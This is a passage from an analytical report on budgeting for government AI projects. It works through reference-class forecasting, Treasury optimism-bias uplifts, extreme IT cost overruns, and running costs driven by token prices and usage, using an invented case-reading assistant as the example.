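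UK roads got their own class even though their average overrun of 20% was close to the 22% for roads in the whole dataset. UK bridges and tunnels were pooled with the rest even though they overran by 60% on average, against 28% for the whole dataset. This is mainly because there were 202 UK roads but only six UK bridges and tunnels. Six projects are too few to show which average is right for UK bridges and tunnels, although the choice changes the uplift on a £100 million bridge by £32 million.

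One factor can also seem to drive overruns when another explains them. Longer projects seemed to overrun more, by 13% for a three-year project and 30% for a ten-year one (p < 0.001). Once the analysts allowed for project type, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.282), probably because the types that overrun most also tend to take longest. If AI projects overran more than other software projects, the reason might likewise be that more of them had to connect to old systems. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI projects with similar connections.

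Departments will have far fewer records than this for years. Suppose they pool 15, of which seven configured products overran by 30% on average and eight bespoke systems by 60%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points within each group. A standard comparison of the averages gives p = 0.27. This doesn't show that the two groups are alike, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from bespoke systems overrunning by 26 points less than configured products to 86 points more. Even if the true difference were 30 points, worth £1.2 million on the assistant's £4 million build, a sample this small would detect it only about one time in five.

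*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can provide evidence that two groups differ, but never that they are the same. To support pooling the groups, an analyst needs an equivalence test, as described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). The analyst first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

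With the same spread of overruns, it would take about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that two identical groups differ by less than 10 points, and about 48 in each to show that they differ by less than 30. Departments will therefore have to pool AI projects by judgement at first, and should say so when they publish an uplift. Oxford Global Projects did this when UK and foreign railways differed almost significantly in their benefits (p = 0.053). It had only 14 UK projects, so it pooled the two groups and recommended testing again with more data.

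### Projects that fit two categories

HM Treasury has a method for a building that is partly standard and partly not. It weights each uplift by its share of the cost. If 30% of a hospital is non-standard and 70% is standard, the combined uplift is:

(30% × 51%) + (70% × 24%) = 15.3% + 16.8% = 32.1%

This example breaks the Treasury's own rule, which allows blending only when the smaller element is more than 35% of the project. The smaller element here is 30%, so the whole hospital should count as standard and get a 24% uplift. On a £100 million hospital, the difference between the blended and standard uplifts is £8.1 million.

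Treating the two parts as separate projects would give the same total cost, since £15.3 million and £16.8 million add up to £32.1 million, but it can give a different duration. HM Treasury blends the duration uplifts of 39% and 4% into 14.5%, which works if the parts follow one another. If builders work on both parts at once and each should take 20 months, the blended uplift gives 22.9 months, but the non-standard part, with its 39% uplift, will take 27.8 months and the hospital cannot open before then.

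HM Treasury reserves blending for building and civil engineering work that cannot be physically separated. Its rule of keeping equipment and outsourcing separate suits AI better. Suppose £1.2 million of the assistant's build cost is for configuring the model and £2.8 million is for connecting it to the case system, with invented uplifts of 30% and 60%. The department would add £360,000 to the first part and £1.68 million to the second, or 51% overall. Keeping the parts separate also lets the department later record each part's actual cost in the right category. The team has to decide in advance which part's budget covers the work between them, such as converting case files into a form the model can read, or both budgets may leave it out.

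Separating the AI component from the rest of a project matters most when the AI is a small part of it. For example, it would have made no sense to apply an AI uplift to the whole MyCity portal because it contained a chatbot.

### Whether AI needs its own category

There is a good case for using ordinary IT categories rather than a separate one for AI. Ramsay and colleagues concluded that the factors affecting the NHS programme mirrored those in research on other healthcare innovations. New York's auditors blamed poor project management and weak oversight of contracts, which have also ruined many software projects that didn't involve AI. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of deployed agents used off-the-shelf models without retraining them, and that teams made the agents reliable mainly through the design of the surrounding system. "AI" is also a label that a sponsor can add or remove at will,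 and it will distinguish very little once most new software includes a model. There is also plenty of cost data on ordinary IT. Oxford Global Projects had records for 5,303 IT projects, 171 of them in the UK, though their overruns are very unevenly spread.

However, those projects date from 2002 to 2017, before anyone deployed today's language models, and some of the newer problems have no close equivalent in them. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked with the old one, which had led one team to run old and new models side by side. Ordinary software updates also break things, but a team can usually specify the correct output and test for it automatically, which is much harder for a summary of a case file. Ramsay and colleagues also found that the novelty of AI left trusts with little guidance and increased uncertainty throughout, although this should fade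 with experience.

These differences justify recording how a system uses AI, but they don't justify putting all AI projects in one category, because their forecast errors wouldn't be similar enough. The department should compare the assistant's build with ordinary IT projects that had to connect to old systems, and record its AI features alongside the estimate. If 20 or 30 finished projects with those features overrun by clearly different amounts than the ordinary IT projects, they should get their own category.

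## Calculating an uplift from few and skewed records

If departments agree on a category for systems like the case-reading assistant, and ten finished projects belong to it, an analyst has to turn ten overruns into one percentage. A single disastrous project can triple the result. The analyst can't dismiss such a project as an outlier, because ordinary IT projects go this badly wrong often enough.

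### From a list of overruns to a percentage

In Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport, the forecaster chooses a reference class, works out the distribution of its overruns, then places the new project at a suitable point in that distribution.

For the distribution, the analyst calculates each project's overrun and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Let the ten invented AI projects have overrun by 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 400%. The analyst then works out what share of the projects did no worse than each figure:

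| Overrun | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 400% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects with this overrun or less | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

On a graph, these pairs form the reference class curve. The department decides how much risk of overspending it will accept and reads off the overrun at that point. If it accepts a one-in-five chance, it uses the 80th percentile (P80), which is 40%, and budgets £5.6 million for the assistant's £4 million build. In Flyvbjerg's example of a £100 million motorway, his curve for 172 road projects had a P80 of 32%, so planners who wanted to be 80% sure of staying within budget would ask for £132 million. Planners who accepted an even chance of overspending would add 15%.

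Placing a project on the curve takes judgement, and Flyvbjerg warns that this can let optimism back in. He would place a project more favourably only if its team had analysed and reduced its risks more thoroughly than the average team in the class.

With ten records, even the P80 depends on the formula. Excel's two percentile functions give 44% and 56% for this list, compared with 40% from the table above. Using 56% instead of 40% would add £640,000 to the assistant's budget, so departments that pool their records also need to agree on a formula.

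The choice of measure matters more:

| Measure | Uplift | Budget for the £4m build |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15% | £4.6m |
| Mean without the 400% project | 19.4% | £4.78m |
| P80 | 40% | £5.6m |
| Mean | 57.5% | £6.3m |

The mean is higher than the P80 because one project had a very large overrun. If all ten projects were the same size, that project would account for £4 of every £5.75 overspent. Flyvbjerg's guidance treats the average overrun as the level that half of all projects exceed. That is roughly true when overruns are spread evenly around the average, but only two of these ten projects had above-average overruns.

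A P80 budget can therefore cover most individual projects and still leave a department short. If each of the ten projects had an estimate of £1 million, P80 budgets would total £14 million, but the projects would cost £15.75 million. For this reason, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Department for Transport, recommends setting contingencies by the mean rather than the median.

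### The IT projects in the 2020 study

A department with no AI records can start from the 5,303 IT projects (171 of them in the UK) in the 2020 Oxford Global Projects study that De Reyck and colleagues reviewed. The table applies the study's figures for the outline business case to the assistant.

| Figure | Uplift | Budget for the £4m build |
|---|---|---|
| Median, UK and international | 0% | £4.0m |
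| UK mean | 12% | £4.48m |
| UK P80 | 47% | £5.88m |
| International mean | 50% | £6.0m |
| International P80 | 60% | £6.4m |
| Treasury upper bound for equipment/development | 200% | £12.0m |

At least half of the IT projects finished on or under budget. As a rule of thumb, Oxford Global Projects suggests setting contingency between the median overrun and the 80th percentile (P80), so the low end for an IT project is zero.

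The Treasury's 200% uplift, which appears to come from a single submarine lift, produces a budget nearly twice as large as the international P80 does. De Reyck and colleagues noticed the same gap at the strategic outline stage, where the study's mean for IT is 69%, and wrote that the 200% "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)".

It is less clear whether to use the UK mean or the international one for the assistant, a choice that changes the uplift by £1.52 million. Oxford Global Projects uses international data only when a UK class has fewer than 20 projects, and IT has 171. De Reyck and colleagues also prefer UK data where there is enough of it, because British approval stages are fairly standardised. However, the study reports no test of whether British and foreign IT projects differ, and the reviewers asked for one. The medians are identical and the P80s are only 13 points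 apart. The gap between the means may therefore come from a few very bad projects that happened to be abroad, which makes the 12% too unreliable to use alone.

The figures for early business case stages are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. In ten of the study's twelve cost classes, the P80 at outline business case is exactly 17 percentage points above the P80 at full business case, whether the class is British roads or foreign and British trains. In eleven of the twelve, the P80 at strategic outline case is 61 or 62 points above it. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so Oxford Global Projects most likely measured overruns against the full business case and added a common allowance for the earlier stages. De Reyck and colleagues also found values in the accompanying spreadsheet that matched to 13 decimal places across different stages. The safest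 IT figures are therefore those for the full business case, with a mean of 42%, a median of 0% and a P80 of 50%.

For schedules, British IT projects look much worse than the Treasury's table implies:

| Figure at outline business case | Uplift | 18 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| International mean (1,318 projects) | 32% | 23.8 months |
| UK median (36 projects) | 51% | 27.2 months |
| Treasury upper bound | 54% | 27.7 months |
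| UK mean (36 projects) | 83% | 32.9 months |
| UK P80 (36 projects) | 157% | 46.3 months |

The Treasury's figure is not quite comparable, because it counts from contract award, while Oxford Global Projects counts from approval of the business case. A department that promises its ministers a launch date at approval needs the measure that starts there. The 83% comes from only 36 projects and could be well off, but it is the best British evidence available on how late a system like the assistant might be.

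The study has benefits data for 211 IT projects, but its tables conflict. One shows that the projects delivered 21% more than forecast on average, and another shows 21% less. De Reyck and colleagues read the figure as a surplus and called IT an anomaly. In both tables, about a fifth of the projects fell short by 85% or more. The UK average is a 29% shortfall, but it comes from 16 projects, fewer than the study's own minimum.

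A department that wants some other percentile can find the full curves in the Department for Transport's *TAG* (2021) optimism bias workbook.

### What the trimmed means leave out

The study's means cover only projects between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For IT, this removes about 265 projects with the largest overruns and another 265 with the largest savings. Oxford Global Projects trims the data because a few extreme results would otherwise push the recommended uplifts very high.

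Trimming has a large effect on the average. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports an average overrun of 73% for 5,360 IT projects, measured from the final decision to invest, and does not mention trimming. The 2020 study's trimmed average at the nearest stage is 42%. The two samples are almost the same size and come from the same Oxford research group, so they probably overlap heavily.

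If they are alike, we can work out roughly how bad the missing projects were. The middle 90% contribute 0.9 × 42%, or 37.8 points, to the overall mean of 73%. The best 5% saved money, so the worst 5% must account for at least the remaining 35.2 points, which means they overran by at least 700% on average.

The assistant's build budget is £5.68 million using the trimmed mean and £6.92 million using the untrimmed one. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme results are an important part of the risk, and that forecasts that ignore them may be unreliable. They asked for a list of the removed projects and an analysis of how the results change with the amount of trimming. They also suggested removing only extreme values that might be data errors.

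Their objection is right for a department's total budget, but trimming makes some sense for a single project. Few teams need a budget that allows for a disaster, and a team given the extra money may spend it anyway. The department could give the assistant's team £5.68 million and put the other £1.24 million towards a central reserve. Twenty such projects would contribute £24.8 million, enough to rescue or close down one or two that went disastrously wrong.

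### Extreme overruns in IT

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared budgets with results for 1,471 IT projects, most of them run by American public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but a sixth of the projects overran their budgets by an average of 200% and their schedules by almost 70%.

The sixth of the projects that overran by 200% added 33 percentage points to the mean overrun. Since the mean was only 27%, the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. A 27% uplift would have been too large for most of these projects and far too small for the others.

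Later samples from the same group have a similar share of runaway projects, but the size of the overruns differs widely. In *Overspend?* (2013), which covers the public sector, 18% of IT projects went out of control, with a typical overrun of 130%. *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), citing a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that almost one in five overran by at least 50%, and that these projects overran by 447% on average. Differing definitions explain part of the gap. A department can still be fairly confident that about one IT project in six will go badly wrong, but much less confident about how much that project will cost.

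Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied the distribution of cost overruns in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. They collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects. The median project cost exactly what its sponsors had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates.

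They found that the large overruns follow a power law, in which very large values become rarer only slowly. The published exponent is 2.3 for projects whose cost at least doubled. To find the chance of exceeding a given cost, an analyst subtracts one from the exponent. Among the projects that doubled, the share that ended up costing more than *x* times the estimate is:

(*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

About 11% of the sample (495 projects) had at least doubled in cost, which gives these approximate results:

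| Final cost compared with the estimate | Share of projects that at least doubled | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times | 59% | 6.2% |
| More than 5 times | 30% | 3.2% |
| More than 10 times | 12% | 1.3% |
| More than 20 times | 5% | 0.5% |

The last two rows are probably too low, because the most extreme projects in the sample had worse overruns than the fitted curve predicts. The Treasury's 200% uplift, in the first row, triples the budget. About 94% of IT projects would have stayed within that, so the uplift is far above any average overrun.

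For an ordinary bell-shaped distribution, the fitted curve would fall away so quickly that a project costing 20 times its estimate would practically never occur. With an exponent of 2.3, three things follow for any average:

- The mean exists but the variance does not, so a margin of error calculated from the standard deviation is meaningless.
- The mean settles down very slowly. Halving its likely error normally takes four times as many records, but here it takes about 20 times as many.
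- The worst case keeps growing. In a sample ten times as large, the largest overrun should be about six times as large, so a small class will usually make IT look safer than it is.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist, because in part of the upper tail the exponent falls below 2, and a power law with an exponent that low has no mean either. This is true of the mathematical curve but too strong for budgeting, because no real project can overrun without limit. The worst overrun in their sample was a small job with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times the estimate. At the same ratio the assistant would cost more than £1.1 billion, and the department would stop it long before then.

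The exponent is not very stable either. It is 3.2 if the fit includes every project that went over budget, and 2.3 if it includes only those whose costs at least doubled. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2026) fitted 10,399 mixed projects, about half of them IT, and got the equivalent of 1.97. An analyst should treat the power law as a warning against trusting the mean of a small class, and should not put any of these exponents into a budget formula.

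The 2022 paper found no significant difference between the tails for small, medium and large projects. The median estimate in the sample was $0.7 million and the mean was $6.6 million, so the assistant's £4 million build is well within the sample's range.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 types of project and concluded that IT is uniquely risky on cost. The risk is easy to miss because bad overruns are rarer in IT than in buildings, but much larger. In the 2026 figures, 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, compared with 28% of buildings, yet the average overrun was 73% for IT and 58% for buildings.

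The 2022 paper's explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in many others. The paper reports a simulation of a project with 300 components, in which a randomly chosen component overran and passed the overrun on to everything connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, the overruns followed a power law with a similar exponent. This shows only that the explanation is possible, because the simulation was set up with two components that had unusually many connections (75 and 25). If it is right, an assistant connected to an old case system should share IT's risk of extreme overruns, while buying ready-made licences should carry less of that risk.

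All of these figures come from one research group, whose sample probably understates IT cost overruns. The group approached 367 firms for the 2022 paper and 29 agreed to share data. Firms that track their costs carefully may also control them better.

### How many records are enough

Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance sets a minimum of ten projects for a reference class. Oxford Global Projects raised the minimum to 20 and described a class of 20 to 30 similar projects as robust. De Reyck and colleagues thought this claim needed evidence, such as a comparison of past uplifts with later project outcomes. They also wanted a test of how well uplifts calculated from some of the projects predicted the outcomes of the others. The reviewers judged the analysis rigorous overall but could not repeat it because the data are confidential.

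Probability theory gives some support to the rule of 20, at least for the P80. Each new record has an 80% chance of falling at or below the true P80, the one an analyst would find with unlimited data. The chance that all *n* records do so is 0.8^*n*, which is 11% for ten records and 4.4% for 14. So an analyst needs 14 records to be 95% confident that the largest overrun in the class exceeds the true P80. The same confidence for the 90th percentile requires 29 records.

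This makes the largest overrun a safe upper limit for the P80, though it may be absurdly high, such as 400%. With a larger class, the analyst can use the second-largest overrun instead. That takes 22 records for 95% confidence, and 20 records give 93%. The rule of 20 is therefore about where the cautious estimate no longer has to depend on the single worst project.

These calculations assume independent records, which the NHS trusts in the chest-scan programme, for example, would not provide.

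Twenty records are far too few to estimate the mean. If one project in 20 is a catastrophe, a class of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, which would make its mean far too low, while a class containing two or three would have a mean that is far too high.

An analyst can show this instability with a bootstrap, one of the checks that De Reyck and colleagues recommended. In the usual version, a computer draws ten records at random from the class, allowing repeats, recalculates the uplift, and does this thousands of times. For the ten invented AI projects, the results depend mainly on how often the 400% project appears:

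| Times the 400% project is drawn | Share of draws | Typical mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 19% |
| Once | 39% | 58% |
| Twice or more | 26% | 96% or higher |

The P80 is steadier, staying between 30% and 60% in about three-quarters of the draws. While an AI class is this small, the department can use the class's P80 cautiously to budget for a single project. To estimate a mean, it needs other data as well.

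### Borrowing from ordinary IT projects

Planners of fusion power stations also lack a record of overruns, because no such station has been completed. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), programmes such as STEP, Britain's planned fusion plant, build mixed reference classes from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Departments budgeting for AI are better placed because they can draw on records from thousands of IT projects, and will soon have a few from AI projects.

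Partial pooling combines the two. The analyst takes a weighted average of the AI mean and the IT mean, and gives the AI mean a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of AI records and *k* is a number chosen beforehand. With ten AI projects, a *k* of 20 and the 2020 study's IT mean of 42%:

uplift = (10/30 × 57.5%) + (20/30 × 42%) = 19.2% + 28% = about 47%

The assistant's build budget comes to about £5.9 million. The 42% applies at the full business case stage, so the AI overruns should be measured from that stage too. AI records would carry more weight in the uplift as they accumulate, from half with 20 projects to nine-tenths with 180.

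*k* is the number of AI records at which the two means count equally. In theory, the best value is the variance of overruns within a class divided by the variance between the classes' true averages. *k* should be large if overruns within a class are erratic, because a few records then give a poor estimate of the class's average. If AI projects are likely to differ greatly from other IT, the IT mean is a poor guide and *k* should be small.

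Nobody can calculate *k* reliably from data like these. The ten AI overruns have a standard deviation of 122 percentage points, so a *k* of 20 implies that the true averages of different classes typically vary by about 27 points. Without the 400% project, the standard deviation is 20 points and the same *k* implies variation of less than 5. If overruns follow a power law, the variance in the formula doesn't exist. Departments should choose *k* by judgement, publish it before they see the results, and check how much the uplift depends on it. Here the uplift depends on it fairly little, since a *k* of 5 gives 52% and a *k* of 50 gives 45%.

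The treatment of extreme projects matters much more:

| AI mean | IT mean | Pooled uplift | Budget for the £4m build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4%, without the 400% project | 42%, trimmed | 34% | £5.4m |
| 57.5%, all ten projects | 42%, trimmed | 47% | £5.9m |
| 57.5%, all ten projects | 73%, all projects | 68% | £6.7m |

The 47% uplift includes the disaster among the AI projects but leaves out those among the IT projects. Treating both classes alike would be more consistent. The department could use 68% to assess value for money, base the project team's budget on 34%, and hold the difference of about £1.3 million centrally.

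### Counting abandoned projects

None of the ten invented AI projects was abandoned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left terminated projects out of their IT averages, because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. They note that including these projects would make the results worse.

As noted earlier, an average comes out too low whether the analyst leaves such projects out or counts only what they had spent. Percentiles offer a way round this, because they depend on the order of the overruns and not on their exact size. The analyst can put each project that stopped because its costs were out of control at the top of the list, above every finished one, without giving it a number. For the ten AI projects, the results are:

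| Abandoned projects added | P80 |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 60% |
| Two | 400% |
| Three | Higher than any finished project's overrun |

In the last row, no budget that the records support would give the department 80% certainty of finishing. Conditional approval, starting with a paid trial, would serve the department better than a larger uplift.

This method would unfairly penalise a project that stopped for a good reason, such as a cheap trial that showed the model couldn't read handwritten letters. The analyst should keep that project in the records but leave it out of the curve. Someone other than the project's sponsor should decide whether the reason was good, because a sponsor could describe almost any failed project as a successful trial.

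## Running costs, falling prices and the ageing of records

The 2020 transport study measures build-cost overruns on 5,303 IT projects but has no figures for what those systems cost to run. The department expects to spend £3 million running the case-reading assistant for three years, which is 43% of its £7 million base estimate. If it kept the assistant for six years at the same annual cost, running costs would be 60% of the total. HM Treasury tells appraisers to count costs over a proposal's whole life, from development to termination, so running costs need to be estimated as carefully as build costs.

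Prisons and roads also cost money to run, but their size limits how much people can use them, so a prison built for 600 people cannot hold 5,000. But an AI supplier that charges by the token can process and bill for eight times the planned amount of text. The Treasury's table is little help in budgeting for this, because its only operating-cost uplift is the 41% for outsourcing.

### Operating costs in the 2020 study

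*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* has a separate class for operating costs. It contains 74 projects dating from 1981 to 2007, none of them in IT. There are 49 railways, 23 roads and two bridges, and only one of the 74, the Humber Bridge, is in the UK. The study gives the results twice, in an overview near the start and in a later table of results, and attaches the same figures to different rows:

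| Class | Overview: mean / median / P80 | Later table: mean / median / P80 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads (23) | 70% / 21% / 185% | 23% / −2% / 77% |
| Rail (49) | 1% / −10% / 40% | 70% / 21% / 185% |
| All 74 | 23% / −2% / 77% | 1% / −10% / 40% |

The overview is almost certainly the correct version. If 23 roads overran by 70% and 49 railways by 1%, their combined average is 23%, as the overview has it. The later table's averages for roads and rail combine to 55%, and two bridges could not bring that down to 1% even if they cost nothing to run. (The study trims extreme values, so its averages need not combine exactly, but trimming would not explain a gap this large.)

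The separate road and rail figures are doubtful in either version, because the study's project list classes Atlanta's metro as a road and the Beijing–Tianjin–Tanggu Expressway as rail. The pooled figures don't depend on those labels. For the assistant, the 23% average would raise three years of running costs to £3.69 million, and the 77% P80 would raise them to £5.31 million.

These percentages are a poor basis for an AI budget because they come from transport and because the study normally compares the forecast with spending in the first year after opening. By that measure, an AI service that met its forecast in the first year would appear to be on budget even if its use doubled in the second year and again in the third.

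### Price errors and usage errors

A bill for model use can differ from its forecast because the price changed, because people used the model more or less than planned, or both:

cost ratio = price ratio × usage ratio

Each ratio is the actual figure divided by the planned one. Suppose the assistant's planned £1 million a year consists of £0.4 million for model use and £0.6 million for staff and support. If the model price falls to 30% of plan and usage rises to eight times plan, the cost ratio is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Model use then costs £0.96 million, and the year's total is £1.56 million.

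| | Usage as planned | Usage eight times the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Price as planned | £1.00m | £3.80m |
| Price at 30% of plan | £0.72m | £1.56m |

Someone who saw only the 56% overrun might conclude that the supplier had raised its prices. If all three years went this way, running costs would total £4.68 million. On the earlier figures, the proposal stops being worthwhile at £4.5 million, unless the extra use also brings extra benefits.

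Even in an office with a fairly steady number of cases, several modest changes can multiply into an eightfold rise in usage. If the caseload is 25% higher than planned, caseworkers ask for 1.6 times as many summaries per case, and each summary takes four times as many tokens, usage is 1.25 × 1.6 × 4 = 8 times the plan. The increase in tokens per summary is quite plausible. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of language models, notes that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, use substantially more tokens per task. They also used to cost far more per token, but that premium disappeared within two quarters of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing a cheap competitor.

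A record therefore needs both the price ratio and the usage ratio. Another project might have a price ratio of 1.2 and a usage ratio of 2, which also multiply to 2.4. Both projects would have the same overrun on model use, but the first team misjudged demand badly, while the second was wrong about both demand and price. An uplift of 140% calculated from the pair would not show this difference, which is what the next team most needs to know.

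### How fast AI prices are falling

In the best-known estimate of falling AI prices, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

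A department that planned on this rate would expect its £0.4 million model bill to fall to about £31,000 in the second year and £2,400 in the third. Three years of model use would cost £0.43 million instead of £1.2 million. Almost no department would save that much, because the estimate applies only to a buyer who wants the same performance every year and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it.

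A buyer who moves to each new model gets more ability for about the same money. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices with models' benchmark scores and found that individual models' prices barely changed and that new models usually launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, while the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7%.

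*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. The price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid fell by only 17%, because they kept choosing better models. The table applies each rate to the assistant's £400,000 bill, assuming usage stays the same.

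| What the department buys in the second year | Annual price change | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the average posted price (Zhu) | +7% | £429,000 |
| The same model as before (Zhu) | −7% | £373,000 |
| The mix that OpenRouter's customers choose (Zhang and colleagues) | −17% | £332,000 |
| The same quality, across the market (Zhu) | −40% | £240,000 |
| The same quality, across the market (Zhang and colleagues) | −71% | £116,000 |
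| The cheapest model with the same benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% | £31,000 |

The rates come from different markets and periods, and the last one measures the cost of answering a question while the others measure the price per token. A model with a lower price per token may save nothing if it uses many more tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen.

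None of the rates is steady enough to extend over a three-year contract. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index happened in two months when several new models arrived, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

The department also cannot avoid changing models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announce a model version's retirement after 11 months and stop serving it after 16. At that rate, the department would have to change the assistant's model at least twice during its three years of operation, with about five months' notice each time. The summaries would need testing again with each change, so a cheaper model may not reduce the total cost. A supplier on a fixed annual fee would also keep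 any saving unless the contract required it to share.

The base estimate should therefore include only the price cuts that the contract guarantees. A team that assumes in its business case that prices will fall 13-fold each year adds a new source of optimism bias to the estimate that the uplift is supposed to correct.

### AI bills over budget

Nearly all the public evidence of AI bills exceeding their budgets comes from companies, and most of it concerns programming tools. The best-documented case is Uber, which reportedly spent its 2026 budget for such tools in four months. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI coding tools every month, at $500 to $2,000 per engineer. It estimates that Uber spent about $24 million over the four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. 江瀚视野's *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*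 (2026) points out that Uber has not disclosed the budget, so the overspend in dollars is unknown.

Other companies have reported larger sums with less detail. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, describes an unnamed company that reportedly spent $500 million in one month on Anthropic's Claude, and another where a single employee spent more than $150,000 a month. The $500 million figure should carry little weight because it is extraordinary for one customer and has no named source. The reported cause, that managers gave staff the tool without setting any limit, is more believable.

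Several other causes recur in these reports:

- **The pilot had a different price structure.** 赵, in *企业AI账单失控*, a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that most employees had used AI through flat-rate subscriptions or pilots with a price cap. Companies discovered the cost of each request only when they extended metered tools to everyone.
- **The tools improved.** InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, links the jump in spending to new models that were much better at programming. Developers used them so much more that bills rose even though tokens had become cheaper.
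- **Managers encouraged heavy use.** Landymore reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

The first of these should worry a public body most. A department could run a successful trial on fixed-price licences, forecast its bill from the trial, and then sign a contract that charges by the token. Staff would have had no reason to limit their use during the trial, and the department would have no record of what that use would cost at per-token prices.

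Benefits did not grow in proportion to use. InternetUA cites data from the software company Jellyfish in which the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others but spent ten times as much. O'Brien (2026) likewise reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that weekly requests to Uber's AI agents had grown 9.4-fold between February and August, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model had fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak. To control costs, Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited each session to 400,000 tokens, and showed engineers the running cost as they worked. It also stored the text of a session for an hour instead of five minutes,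 so that it did not have to pay to process all of it again when an engineer returned from a break. 江瀚视野 adds that each employee can spend up to $1,500 a month on each tool, and can ask for more.

These measures show why usage records need a stated unit. Uber's number of requests rose sharply and its price per request fell. But a limit on tokens per session cuts the cost of a request even if the supplier's price per token stays the same. The department should separately record the assistant's cases, summaries per case, tokens per summary and price per token.

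No report of a company's overspending gives both an original budget and a final annual bill, so none can go into a reference class. The reported cases are also the most striking ones. The reports do support setting a spending limit before launch, which an uplift cannot replace. A team that added 200% to its model budget because of Uber's experience would have three times as much to spend, but no greater incentive to spend it well.

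In the example, running costs can reach £1.5 million a year before the proposal stops being worthwhile. If staff and support cost £0.6 million as planned, the department could limit model use to £0.9 million, releasing £0.4 million to the team and holding the other £0.5 million centrally. If staff and support overran by the transport study's 23%, the limit would have to fall to about £0.76 million. This allowance comes from how much the proposal can spend and still be worthwhile rather than from a track record, but it is easier to defend than a percentage taken from railway projects.

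A spending limit can leave demand unmet. If the department in the earlier example had capped spending on model use at the original £0.4 million, caseworkers could have used 3.3 times the planned volume, because the price was 30% of plan. They wanted eight times the planned volume, so the cap would have covered about 42% of their demand. The budget would show no overrun, and any harm would appear as a shortfall in benefits. An analyst who compares projects therefore needs to know which of them reached a limit.

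### What becomes outdated in a record

Changes in models' abilities can also make an AI record outdated, and they happen about as quickly as changes in prices. Zhang and colleagues counted about eleven new model versions a year that ranked in the top tenth of those available. The labour needed to write software is changing too. Mills reports that AI agents now submit more than 70% of Uber's code changes, and METR's two trials suggest that a forecast of coding time from early 2025 is already unreliable.

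Other parts of a deployment probably change more slowly. In the NHS chest-scan programme, for example, slow contracting and repeated approvals held up many trusts, and a better model would not have shortened either process. Data work depends largely on the state of old systems, and some of the government's riskiest ones still lacked money for repairs in 2025. But a model that reads scanned letters well could remove much of the work of converting old files, so data preparation may change faster than the systems that hold the data.

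The evidence on how quickly staff adopt AI tools is mixed. Uber's engineers took up their new coding assistant within months, according to Huxiu, whereas about a third of the trusts in the chest-scan programme were still not using its tools almost two years after the launch. Engineers could start using the assistant by themselves, but radiologists had to wait for their trust to buy, connect and approve the software, so the delay may have come from the trusts rather than their staff.

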